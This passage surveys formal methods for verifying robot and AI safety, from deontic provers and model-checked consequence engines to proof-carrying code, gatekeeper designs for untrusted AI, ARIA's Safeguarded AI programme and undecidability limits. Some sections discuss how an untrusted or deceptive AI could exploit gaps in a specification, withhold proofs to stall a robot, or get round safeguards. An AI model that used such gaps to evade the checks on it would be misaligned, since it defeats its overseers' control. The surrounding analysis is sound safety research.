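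Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that a robot would run into trouble even if the ethics were trivial. He imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. A perfect reasoner for this rule is easy to write. When the operator orders the robot to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, it correctly refuses. The operator then turns the robot to face the red tower and tells it to go straight ahead. The robot has no axiom linking "go straight" to a collapsing tower, so it drives into the cans. It failed to work out what its action would change, a problem closely related to the frame problem.

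After Briggs adds the missing axiom, the operator lies to the robot, saying that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green. The next version gives its sensor readings priority over the operator's statements, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. A later version no longer accepts claims from an operator who has once given a forbidden order, which makes it useless to honest people who gave one because they mixed up two towers. In each case, the reasoner's conclusion follows from the information in its memory.

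*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), a later paper from the programme, addresses part of this problem. It considers a machine that receives contradictory reports from other machines and still has to recommend an action soon. Its reasoner can withdraw a conclusion when a better argument arrives, and it can assign a strength to a statement instead of treating it as simply true. A checker can still confirm that each step follows a permitted pattern of inference, but some of these patterns give conclusions that are only likely. "Provably permissible" therefore means something weaker here than it did for the two robots in intensive care.

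### Putting the logic in the operating system

A prover that vets actions is useless if somebody can switch it off or bypass it. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a hypothetical hospital company that has removed its expensive ethical controls and installs a third-party "deep empathy" module in its robots. One robot cares for a dying man who worries about leaving his daughter penniless. It comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and it decides to do the same.

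One proposal would put an "ethical substrate" in every robot operating system, as a layer between the sensors and motors and all higher-level software. Every plan, and ideally every change to the software, would have to pass through this layer. Each module would come with a formal description of the information it holds and what it classifies as obligatory, optional and forbidden. The substrate would combine these descriptions with the robot's own rules and search for a contradiction.

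In a small demonstration, the relevant statements are:

- The empathy module makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs.
- Another module has recorded that the patient needs money, and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
- The robot's own knowledge is that taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money, that it must have money to give it, and that it can get money only by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity.
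- Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module passes a check on its own, but together their statements imply that the robot will do something forbidden. SNARK, a prover from the institute that built Shakey, found this contradiction automatically. The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the whole set consistent again.

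This is a good argument for checking modules jointly, but it depends on each module's description being accurate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work by neural networks "or even by throwing darts at a wall", as long as it comes with a description. If a supplier's description omits the obligation to take care of the patient's needs, the contradiction disappears and the robot may sell the drugs.

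The researchers also acknowledged that they were far from building this. Their laboratory had no operating-system-level access to medical or military robots. Their existing system ran above the operating system and reasoned about ethics only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, which they said fell short of their requirement. Nobody had verified the substrate's own software either, and they thought few people had the training to do it.

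### Checking effects instead of proving permission

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) considered making an agent prove that each action is harmless before executing it. They called the idea elegant but computationally intractable, and instead restricted how people can describe harm so that a planner could test those descriptions with little computation.

"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two kinds of instruction for an agent. *Dont-disturb* forbids the agent to make a given condition false at any point, and it overrides human orders. *Restore* requires the agent to undo certain changes by the end of the plan, for example by recompressing files that it had to uncompress. A direct order overrides *restore*.

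Their main example is a software agent that has to free disk space. The constraint is dont-disturb(f is on tape ∨ f exists), which covers every file f. When the planner considers deleting the file paper.tex, it compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds that the two conflict if paper.tex has no copy on tape. There are four possible responses:

- If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can ignore the conflict. Here the file still exists, so this doesn't apply.
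- If the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false. Deletion has no such condition.
- The planner can remove the harm in another way, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- Otherwise it must refuse to add the action and look for a different one.

The time each test takes grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. If an action has 5 effects and the constraint has 20 parts, the planner needs about 100 comparisons and no open-ended search for a proof. Finding a safe plan can still take a long time, and the planner may search forever once the constraints have excluded the easy plans.

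Chisholm's problem cannot arise here, because any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent. The constraints only forbid the agent from causing new violations, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. For the same reason, they cannot require it to help anyone. If a fire door is already open when the delivery robot receives its order, a constraint about keeping fire doors shut does not require the robot to close it.

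The test that takes little computation also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. These assumptions are roughly true of a disk with one user. In a hospital corridor all three are false, and the robot's action and somebody else's can combine to harm a person.

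### Verifying the chooser once

Engineers can prove in advance that the component that chooses between actions always follows its ethical rule, instead of proving that each action is permitted. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) did this for a "consequence engine" in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. The engine simulates every action open to the robot, predicts what will happen to the robot and the people nearby, and passes on only the actions with the best predicted outcomes for people. The robot then picks the one that best serves its own goal.

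Alan Winfield and two colleagues had already built such an engine for e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others played the part of humans heading for the hole. The robot could save a "human" by driving towards it, because the "human" would then swerve to avoid a collision. With one "human" in danger, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise and on which "human" moved first.

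To verify the engine, Dennis and colleagues rewrote it in a language that their model checker could process and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of the two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. It did prove that whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, the person doesn't fall.

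A second tool calculated probabilities for the same grid and found that the first human never falls in, while the second falls in about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always takes it to the corner nearest its target, and from there it often cannot reach the second human. These results differ greatly from those of the e-puck experiments, which the paper attributes mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can reach any square in one step.

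They then checked the engine outside the grid. The model checker gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it had predicted the same for every other action. An earlier project by Dennis, Fisher and others on autonomous vehicles had a similar result. The vehicle's agent never carries out a plan that it has identified as unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and then it chooses the least unethical one.

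Like the earlier proof about the rescue robot's program, these theorems cover only decisions, so the engine's predictions may still be wrong. The engine in the 2015 paper looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones. It also ranks outcomes the same way in all circumstances.

### Asimov's laws on two small humanoids

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the idea to NAO robots, which are roughly knee-high humanoids. They used Asimov's three laws as a test code but stressed that the laws are not a serious code of ethics. The laws put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. If every task the ordinary software proposes would let a human get too close to danger, a planner adds three tasks in which the robot walks to a point on the human's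 path. A decision module compares the simulated results law by law, and a recorder logs the reasons for each decision.

The model checker tested one property for each law. The property for human safety is that the module never selects a task when it has calculated that another would keep the human safer. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took under a minute. With three tasks, the team stopped the program after a week without a result. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. This reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, and the proofs took between 64 and 76 hours.

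The team considers three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. In the rescue trials, however, the module compared five: two objects to walk to and three interception points. The result very probably holds for five as well, because the comparison works on pairs of tasks, but this is informal reasoning that the team didn't verify with the model checker.

The trials took place in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with one object marked as dangerous and another as safe. A second NAO played the human. The team reports five demonstrations, each a single run that it describes as representative of several:

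- Left to itself, the robot avoided the dangerous object even though its goal was there.
- When the "human" ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it went.
- When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot gave up its own goal and got in the way.
- It did the same when the "human" had ordered it to go elsewhere, and obeyed the order afterwards.
- With an extra rule about waiting time, it intercepted the "human" later and more accurately.

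In two of these rescues the robot arrived from the side instead of from the front, because its simulation had got the walking times slightly wrong. The robot made up for the error by replanning about once a second, and it had plenty of time to do so because the "human" walked at 2 centimetres per second.

Bremner and colleagues claim to show only that the robot's "actions are taken for the right reasons". Their simulation assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops half a metre from the robot. A porter in a hurry would walk round the robot and reach the danger, even though the robot had chosen correctly among its predictions, as the proof guarantees. The team suggests adding a runtime monitor so that the robot can react when an assumption fails.

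### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still formalising ethical theories. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), for example, presents a logic for Kant's Formula of Universal Law, under which people should act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Other researchers attach formal reasoning to machines that learn by trial and error. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) does this with an ethics module that a reasoning unit controls.

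*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) raises a problem with using deontic logic to steer a moving robot. The logic classifies actions as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, while a controller adjusts speeds and distances continuously. Passing a patient at 40 centimetres and at 2 metres may both be permitted, though one is clearly better. The paper proposes turning each norm into a degree of compliance that a controller can try to increase. To prove that an action is permitted, somebody would then have to decide what degree of compliance is enough.

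*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a short C program that compares candidate actions without searching for a proof at the moment of decision. It uses a table of ethical properties with priorities, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program starts at the highest priority and prefers the action that violates fewer properties at that level. If the actions tie, it moves down to the next priority. People can also mark a property as hard, and the program then rejects any action that violates it, unless every action does.

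In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life and lying would violate truthfulness, so the program ranks the lie higher, at priority 100. Nobody has to write an exception that permits lying to attackers. The program also records that the lie violated truthfulness, whereas in standard deontic logic a broken duty can lead to a contradiction, as in the Jones example.

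If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the code doesn't settle the choice, and a person can then decide. Such ties will be undesirably common because each property is either violated or not. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers ten therefore rank equally on protection of life. Drechsler and Plump mention quantitative risk as a possible extension. They also point out that the program receives its facts, such as whether an action manipulates somebody, from another component that must interpret the real situation. Their formal guarantee doesn't cover that component.

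## Could a stronger AI write the proof and a small program check it?

The robots described so far depend on a prover or model checker that their designers trust, which limits them to what that software can work out. The model checker that Bremner and colleagues used took about three days per proof for a choice between three tasks. A more capable AI might find proofs much faster, but nobody can inspect its neural network and rule out that it is mistaken or deceptive. Several researchers have therefore proposed that the AI write the proof and a small program that people understand check it, so that nobody has to trust the AI.

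### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose a prover can choose among 10 inferences at every step, and the shortest proof has 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ sequences of that length, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. A program that checks the finished proof has to examine only 20 steps.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains why it is generally easier to check a proof than to find one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. But a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has only 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

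Splitting a proof into parts can make the search much shorter. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof is one of 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If somebody supplies the right halfway statement, the prover needs two searches among 2²⁰ sequences each, or about 2.1 million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that language models will supply such statements. The block-clearing prover needed this kind of help when it had to find a stronger theorem. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make a false proof pass, because the checker tests only the finished steps.

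### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, operating systems posed a smaller version of this problem. The kernel is the core of an operating system and has access to the whole machine. Some users want to run their own code inside it for speed, such as a packet filter, which inspects each incoming network message and decides whether to pass it on. A faulty filter can crash the machine. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), proposed proof-carrying code, which works like this:

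1. The kernel publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only bytes inside the message.
2. The producer writes the filter, derives the statement that must be true if the code is to obey the policy, and finds a proof of it.
3. The producer sends the code and the proof together.
4. The kernel derives the statement again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
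5. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Suppose a filter reads byte 20 after testing that the message is longer than 20 bytes. From this code, the kernel derives the statement that for every length L, if L > 20, then 20 < L, which is easy to prove. If an attacker removes the test, the kernel instead derives that 20 < L for every L. This is false, so no proof of it can pass.

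The kernel therefore doesn't need a signature from the producer or a trusted third party. Someone could change both the code and the proof and still pass the check, but the new code would also obey the policy.

Generating the proofs was Necula and Lee's main practical difficulty. They wrote several packet filters by hand in assembly language, and their prover, which they called primitive, took about 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help. When it got stuck, the programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic, which the system saved for later sessions. The programs were short, and the policy covered only safe execution, so a filter that satisfied it could still discard the wrong messages.

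### Contracts in hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and to the machines it might control. Their proposal has roughly these steps:

1. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice missing requirements.
2. AI systems discover the knowledge and algorithms that the task needs, probably by training neural networks.
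3. An AI turns the result into ordinary program code, either by writing it directly or by analysing what the trained network does internally.
4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification.
5. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs only code that passes.

They write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They consider steps 3 and 4 the hard ones, and expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify.

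A provably compliant system is anything that provably meets a formal specification, whether software, hardware or a social institution. A provable contract is a rule in secure hardware that checks compliance before a physical action. For example, a drone's contract might prevent it from taking off without a proof of safety. Further contracts would control how people can change those contracts, for instance by a vote.

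Several contracts can protect against the same attack. In one scenario, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to defeat all three safeguards. Much of the necessary hardware did not exist in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable proofs of tamper detection and "provably valid sensors" among the open problems.

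They also argue that this is the only way to guarantee control of AGI. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. They conclude that if a system cannot be proved safe, there must be a way to violate its safety, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it.

That conclusion is too strong for a robot. The lack of a proof shows that the axioms allow a violation, but the violation may be impossible in the actual building. If the hospital's axioms omit the limit on walking speed, the contact requirement has no proof, even in a ward where nobody can run. The argument does give designers a good reason to find out which fact is missing.

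### One command through the gatekeeper

The delivery robot's gatekeeper can work the same way as the kernel. By the earlier calculation, the gap between the robot and an approaching person shrinks by at most 2.5 metres while the robot brakes from 1 metre per second. The gatekeeper therefore approves a command only if it comes with a proof that the gap will still be at least 2.5 metres when the command ends.

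1. An AI on the hospital's server proposes that the robot drive on at 1 metre per second for 0.1 seconds.
2. The robot's sensor puts the nearest person 2.9 metres away.
3. The gatekeeper builds the statement to be proved: if the nearest person is 2.9 metres away and walks at up to 1.5 metres per second, the gap after the command is at least 2.5 metres.
4. The AI returns a proof. The gap shrinks by at most (1 + 1.5) × 0.1 = 0.25 metres, which leaves 2.65 metres.
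5. The checker confirms the steps, and the command reaches the motors.

If the person keeps walking towards the robot, the next reading is 2.65 metres. Another 0.1 seconds of driving could reduce the gap to 2.4 metres, so no valid proof exists. The gatekeeper applies the brakes, and the robot stops with at least 15 centimetres to spare.

The gatekeeper has to build the statement to be proved. If the server supplied it, the AI could send a valid proof about a person 10 metres away, even if the real person were much closer.

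| Part | Trusted? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI that proposes commands | No | A dangerous proposal gets no valid proof |
| AI that writes proofs | No | The checker rejects a bad proof, and the robot brakes |
| Network link to the server | No | A proof arrives late or damaged, and the robot brakes |
| Specification | Yes | The robot may do harm that the specification permits |
| World model | Yes | The robot may hit a porter who runs |
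| Sensor | Yes | The proof starts from the wrong distance |
| Gatekeeper, including its checker and processor | Yes | A command may pass without a valid proof |
| Brakes and motor wiring | Yes | The robot may not stop, or a command may bypass the gatekeeper |

In this example the gatekeeper could easily do the arithmetic without an AI. A separate prover is more useful when the proof needs a long search, for example to show that a route past several people and two lifts always leaves the robot somewhere safe to stop. Another drawback of the simple rule is that the robot never starts moving at full speed in a corridor where somebody is always within 2.75 metres.

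An untrusted AI can also halt the robot by sending no proofs. Halting satisfies the contact requirement, but a patient may be waiting for the medicine.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a wider family of designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in powerful AI. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways round its precautions within a day.

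Each design in the family has three parts, and the paper grades possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Its job | A weak version | A strong version | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the AI's outputs do to the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | People walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the brakes work |
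| Specification | Defines the acceptable effects | A sentence that another AI interprets | A comprehensive set of formal requirements written by people | The robot is at rest whenever it touches a person |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure | Every approved command leaves a gap of at least 2.5 metres |

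In the notation φ ⇒ ψ, φ comes from the world model, ψ is the specification, and the verifier establishes that φ implies ψ. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple and colleagues allow the deployed AI to be a neural network, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its output meets the specification.

The world model can contain a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of an exact prediction, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of them. For example, the limit of 1.5 metres per second covers a visitor who stops, turns round or walks straight at the robot.

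The guarantee can also account for possible errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the specification then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each command counts as one step, a robot that receives 10 commands a second goes through 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. The guarantee for the whole shift is only about 75% if ε is one in a million, and about 99.97% if ε is one in a billion. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε separately from the proof.

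One of the paper's examples is a household robot that cleans, fetches things and moves around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Writing this requirement formally would take definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theories of both but acknowledge that harm is vague and has disputed borderline cases.

They suggest stating requirements for the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For a self-driving car, a collision is easier to define than correct recognition of every pedestrian. Their example car also has a runtime monitor and a backup system with a smaller specification for situations outside the main model.

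A fully correct and fully general robot would need the highest grade of specification, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Nobody has written such a specification.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a system of this kind. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

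The plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages for world models, specifications and proofs, along with software to check the proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the resulting ["gatekeeper AI"] to problems that ARIA chose as safety-critical, such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine teams in the third part.

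ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025 and put the £18 million into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than open access to a general-purpose chatbot, but concluded that dangerous capabilities were becoming openly available regardless. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now puts more effort into protecting software that other people's AI might attack.

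By August 2026, 7 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists had closed and 15 were still active. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. A team working on medicine supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. In late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It said it was still building and testing the toolkit.

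None of these results is a gatekeeper for a robot. Ammann mentions robots in human environments only in a long list of possible applications. The planned tools could still be useful for robots because they would handle certificates other than line-by-line proofs. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a machine so that the number keeps falling as the machine moves until it settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. An AI may need a lot of training to find such a function, but checking it takes much less computation.

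### Proof by questioning

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes a different kind of check, the interactive proof. A weak verifier asks unpredictable questions of a stronger prover that may be lying. This never gives complete certainty, but it can make the chance that a lie goes undetected as small as desired.

In Carlson's simplest example, the verifier cannot tell red from green, and the prover claims that two wallets have different colours. The verifier holds the wallets behind her back, randomly decides whether to switch them, and then asks the prover which is which. If the wallets look the same to him, he has a 50% chance of guessing correctly each time. His chance of getting through 20 rounds is about one in a million, and through 100 rounds it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

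Another technique checks counts. The prover gives the number of ways to make a logical formula true, and the verifier queries it about simpler and simpler versions until it reaches one it can work out alone. If the first count was false, the prover has to keep giving false answers to stay consistent, and the verifier is very likely to detect this at the end.

To use this on the delivery robot, engineers would have to turn a safety requirement, such as the ban on entering the radiotherapy rooms, into a counting problem. The robot's model has 200 positions, 10 battery levels, a drawer and 12 doors, so 25 yes-or-no variables can describe its state. The engineers write a formula that is true if the robot is outside the radiotherapy rooms and its program's next move takes it inside. If no setting of the variables makes the formula true, a robot that starts outside never enters. So the server has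 to show the robot's checker that the number of settings that make the formula true is zero.

The standard method first turns the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes x × y. The sum of the resulting polynomial over all 2²⁵ settings is the count. The questioning then takes 25 rounds:

1. The server sends a short polynomial in one variable, which it claims is the sum over all the variables still to come.
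2. The checker tests that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the previous total, which is zero in the first round.
3. The checker picks a random number for the variable. The value of the short polynomial at that number becomes the new total.

After the last round, the checker evaluates the original polynomial at the chosen numbers and compares the result with the final total. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. If no variable occurs to a higher power than d, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 25d/p. With d = 100 and p = 2¹²⁷ − 1, this is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

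A laptop could count 2²⁵ settings, about 34 million, without help. The method is useful when the model is too large for the robot's computer but not for the server's, because the server generally still has to do the whole count.

Carlson suggests representing the axioms and rules of an AI's control system as prime numbers, so that methods from number theory apply. He lists four things any such check needs: a property to test, an interactive method for testing it, a representation of the property that suits the method, and a compatible source of random numbers. The representation is the hardest to supply for a robot. Engineers can encode "outside the radiotherapy rooms" on a fixed map, but Carlson acknowledges that the field has no precise definition of "safety".

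He also warns that the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ describes errors in the test, not the chance that a given behaviour is unsafe. If the robot's brakes fail once in a million stops, further rounds of questions will not protect the patient in front of it.

### The statement being proved

With either kind of check, a hospital could use an AI that it has strong reason to distrust. It could also replace the AI with a stronger one without examining the new one's goals, because a stronger AI still can't prove a false statement. This improves on the earlier systems, in which a bug in the prover could let a forbidden action through.

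But the untrusted AI still chooses among the commands that pass the check. The contact requirement allows the robot to park in front of a fire exit or take the medicine to the wrong room. A conventional program would do this only by accident, whereas an AI with its own aims could search for harmful actions that the specification allows. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that a measure used to stand in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. A stronger AI may therefore need a more accurate specification, even though the checker can stay the same.

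AI can help people write the specification, for example by finding cases where two drafts disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that language models could write much of the world model. The checker cannot test whether the specification and world model fit the ward, so people who used AI-written versions without reading them would be trusting the AI again. As AI produces more proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which part of ARIA's programme aims to help people audit.

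The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that a safety proof for a real AGI would stay relevant after the next revision of physics. A safety proof for a delivery robot is more likely to become irrelevant because of an ordinary change to its surroundings, such as a new doorway in a corridor.

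## Can any prover settle every question about a robot's behaviour?

When the gatekeeper receives no valid proof for a command, the command may be unsafe, it may be safe but the AI has failed to find the proof, or it may be safe but have no proof. Theorems from the 1930s imply that no prover can eliminate this last possibility for every program. Some authors have concluded that nobody can verify whether a robot behaves ethically, but that conclusion usually depends on assumptions that a robot's designers can avoid.

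### A robot that does the opposite

Suppose a company sells a safety verifier for hospital robots. A customer can enter the text of any robot program. The verifier returns "safe" if a robot running the program will never issue a command to enter the radiotherapy rooms, and "unsafe" otherwise. The company promises that the verifier always returns a result and that the result is always correct.

An engineer then writes a program called Contrary:

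1. Read Contrary's own text from memory.
2. Run the verifier on that text.
3. If the answer is "safe", enter the radiotherapy rooms.
4. If the answer is "unsafe", stay at the charging station for ever.

If the verifier returns "safe", the robot enters the rooms, and if it returns "unsafe", the robot never does. Either answer is wrong, so the company can't keep its promise. This holds whether the verifier is a theorem prover, a model checker or a far more advanced AI, as long as the robot can run it.

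The verifier might also run for ever without answering. The robot then never gets past line 2, so it never enters the rooms, and Contrary is safe. A person who knows that the verifier never gives a wrong answer can work this out, although the verifier never returns "safe".

### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop, a question called the halting problem. One can run the program and answer "yes" when it stops, but if it never stops, this method never answers. Logicians call such a question semi-decidable, because a procedure can confirm every "yes" but may never return a "no".

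A statement in first-order logic is valid if it is true whatever its symbols stand for. A conclusion follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when "the axioms imply the conclusion" is valid. Complete provers for first-order logic eventually confirm every valid statement, but in 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can also detect every statement that isn't valid. Turing showed how to describe a program's steps in axioms that imply "the program stops" exactly when the program does stop. A procedure that could always tell whether a statement is valid would therefore solve the halting problem.

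Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows a limit that comes from a prover's axioms, however it searches for proofs. If a theory is consistent (it proves no contradiction), has axioms that a program can list, and includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers with addition and multiplication, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in that theory.

The halting problem shows why no prover can settle every question about a robot's behaviour. Suppose a theory could prove, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. One could then run any program while searching for such a proof, and either the program would stop or the search would find a proof. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some program never stops even though the theory cannot prove it. One can add the missing statement as an axiom, but the new theory has a gap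 of the same kind.

Gödel's completeness theorem, which Tegmark and Omohundro use in their argument about AGI, guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every structure that fits the axioms, so it doesn't rule out unprovable truths. An unprovable truth about whole numbers is false in some other structure that fits the axioms, for example one with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A robot may therefore be safe even though no proof exists, because the only violation the axioms allow happens at a moment that no real clock would ever reach.

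Henry Rice extended the halting result in the early 1950s by proving that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a computer can still decide whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines.

### The engineer in custody

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns the halting problem into a moral dilemma. It begins with runaway trolleys, where an agent may fail to do the right thing for familiar reasons. Both options may injure somebody, or the agent may shoot a villainess at the railway switch without knowing that the switch has rusted in place.

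In their final case, there is exactly one right choice, all the information is available, and nothing happens by chance. The villainess, who says she has reformed, has written the software for a new set of railway switches and hands over its source code. A robot guard has to release her if the software never sends a train onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody if it does so on any input. No algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might hand over.

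She can even promise that her software always finishes quickly, in a time proportional to the length of its input. This rules out endless loops, so it seems to avoid the halting problem. But suppose her software contains some other program, X, and works like this:

1. Measure the length of the input, n.
2. Run the first n steps of X.
3. If X has stopped by then, send the train onto the closed track.
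4. Otherwise, set the switch correctly.

Each run is short and easy to check, but a dangerous input exists if and only if X eventually stops. To determine whether one exists, the guard would have to solve the halting problem for X.

Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a right choice exists, and that it would be best never to develop them. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, and they concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against such weapons, which seldom have to judge a stranger's source code before firing. Arguments about mistaken identity and accountability are more direct.

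One of Englert and colleagues' recommendations is more useful for robots. They want producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. As with proof-carrying code, the railway then installs only software with a valid proof. If the engineer supplies no proof, the guard still can't tell whether she is guilty, but the railway doesn't install her software, so it can't harm the people on the track.

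### An observer with full access

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute an output and stop. A robot's program repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each cycle has to end in a finite time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann proved two related theorems for programs of this kind in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021). The theorems concern an observer who can read a robot's program and watch the robot for any finite period. The observer wants to know whether the robot's actions will always have some property P, such as being legal or ethical.

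P must be non-trivial. Roughly, this means that some robot program always satisfies P, but changing only that program's actions, and not its sensing or reasoning, can make the robot violate P.

The first theorem assumes that robots can use unlimited memory. Given any program X, one can build a robot that does the following in each cycle:

1. Act as the program that satisfies P would.
2. Run another 100 steps of X and store the result.
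3. If X has stopped, switch permanently to the actions that violate P.

This robot always satisfies P if and only if X never stops, so no algorithm can give the observer the right answer for all such robots. For example, X could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, a delivery robot that stays out of the radiotherapy rooms until it finds such a number will never enter them. Watching the robot stay out for ten years wouldn't show whether it always will.

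The second theorem concerns messages between robots, and it also covers robots with limited memory. In a difficult situation, one robot can send another an instruction, such as to turn left or right at a junction where turning left is ethical and turning right is not. The observer has a module that receives both robots' programs and the second robot's internal state and situation. The module must answer "yes" or "no", and never "I don't know", in finite time to whether the first robot's instruction will satisfy P.

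Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann build a robot that calls this module before it sends an instruction. The robot uses it to check whether a robot with the receiver's program would, in its place, send an instruction that satisfies P. If the answer is "yes", the robot sends an instruction that violates P, and if the answer is "no", it sends one that satisfies P. When two copies of this robot meet, they have the same program, so the module's answer is about the instruction that the first copy is about to send, and the answer is wrong.

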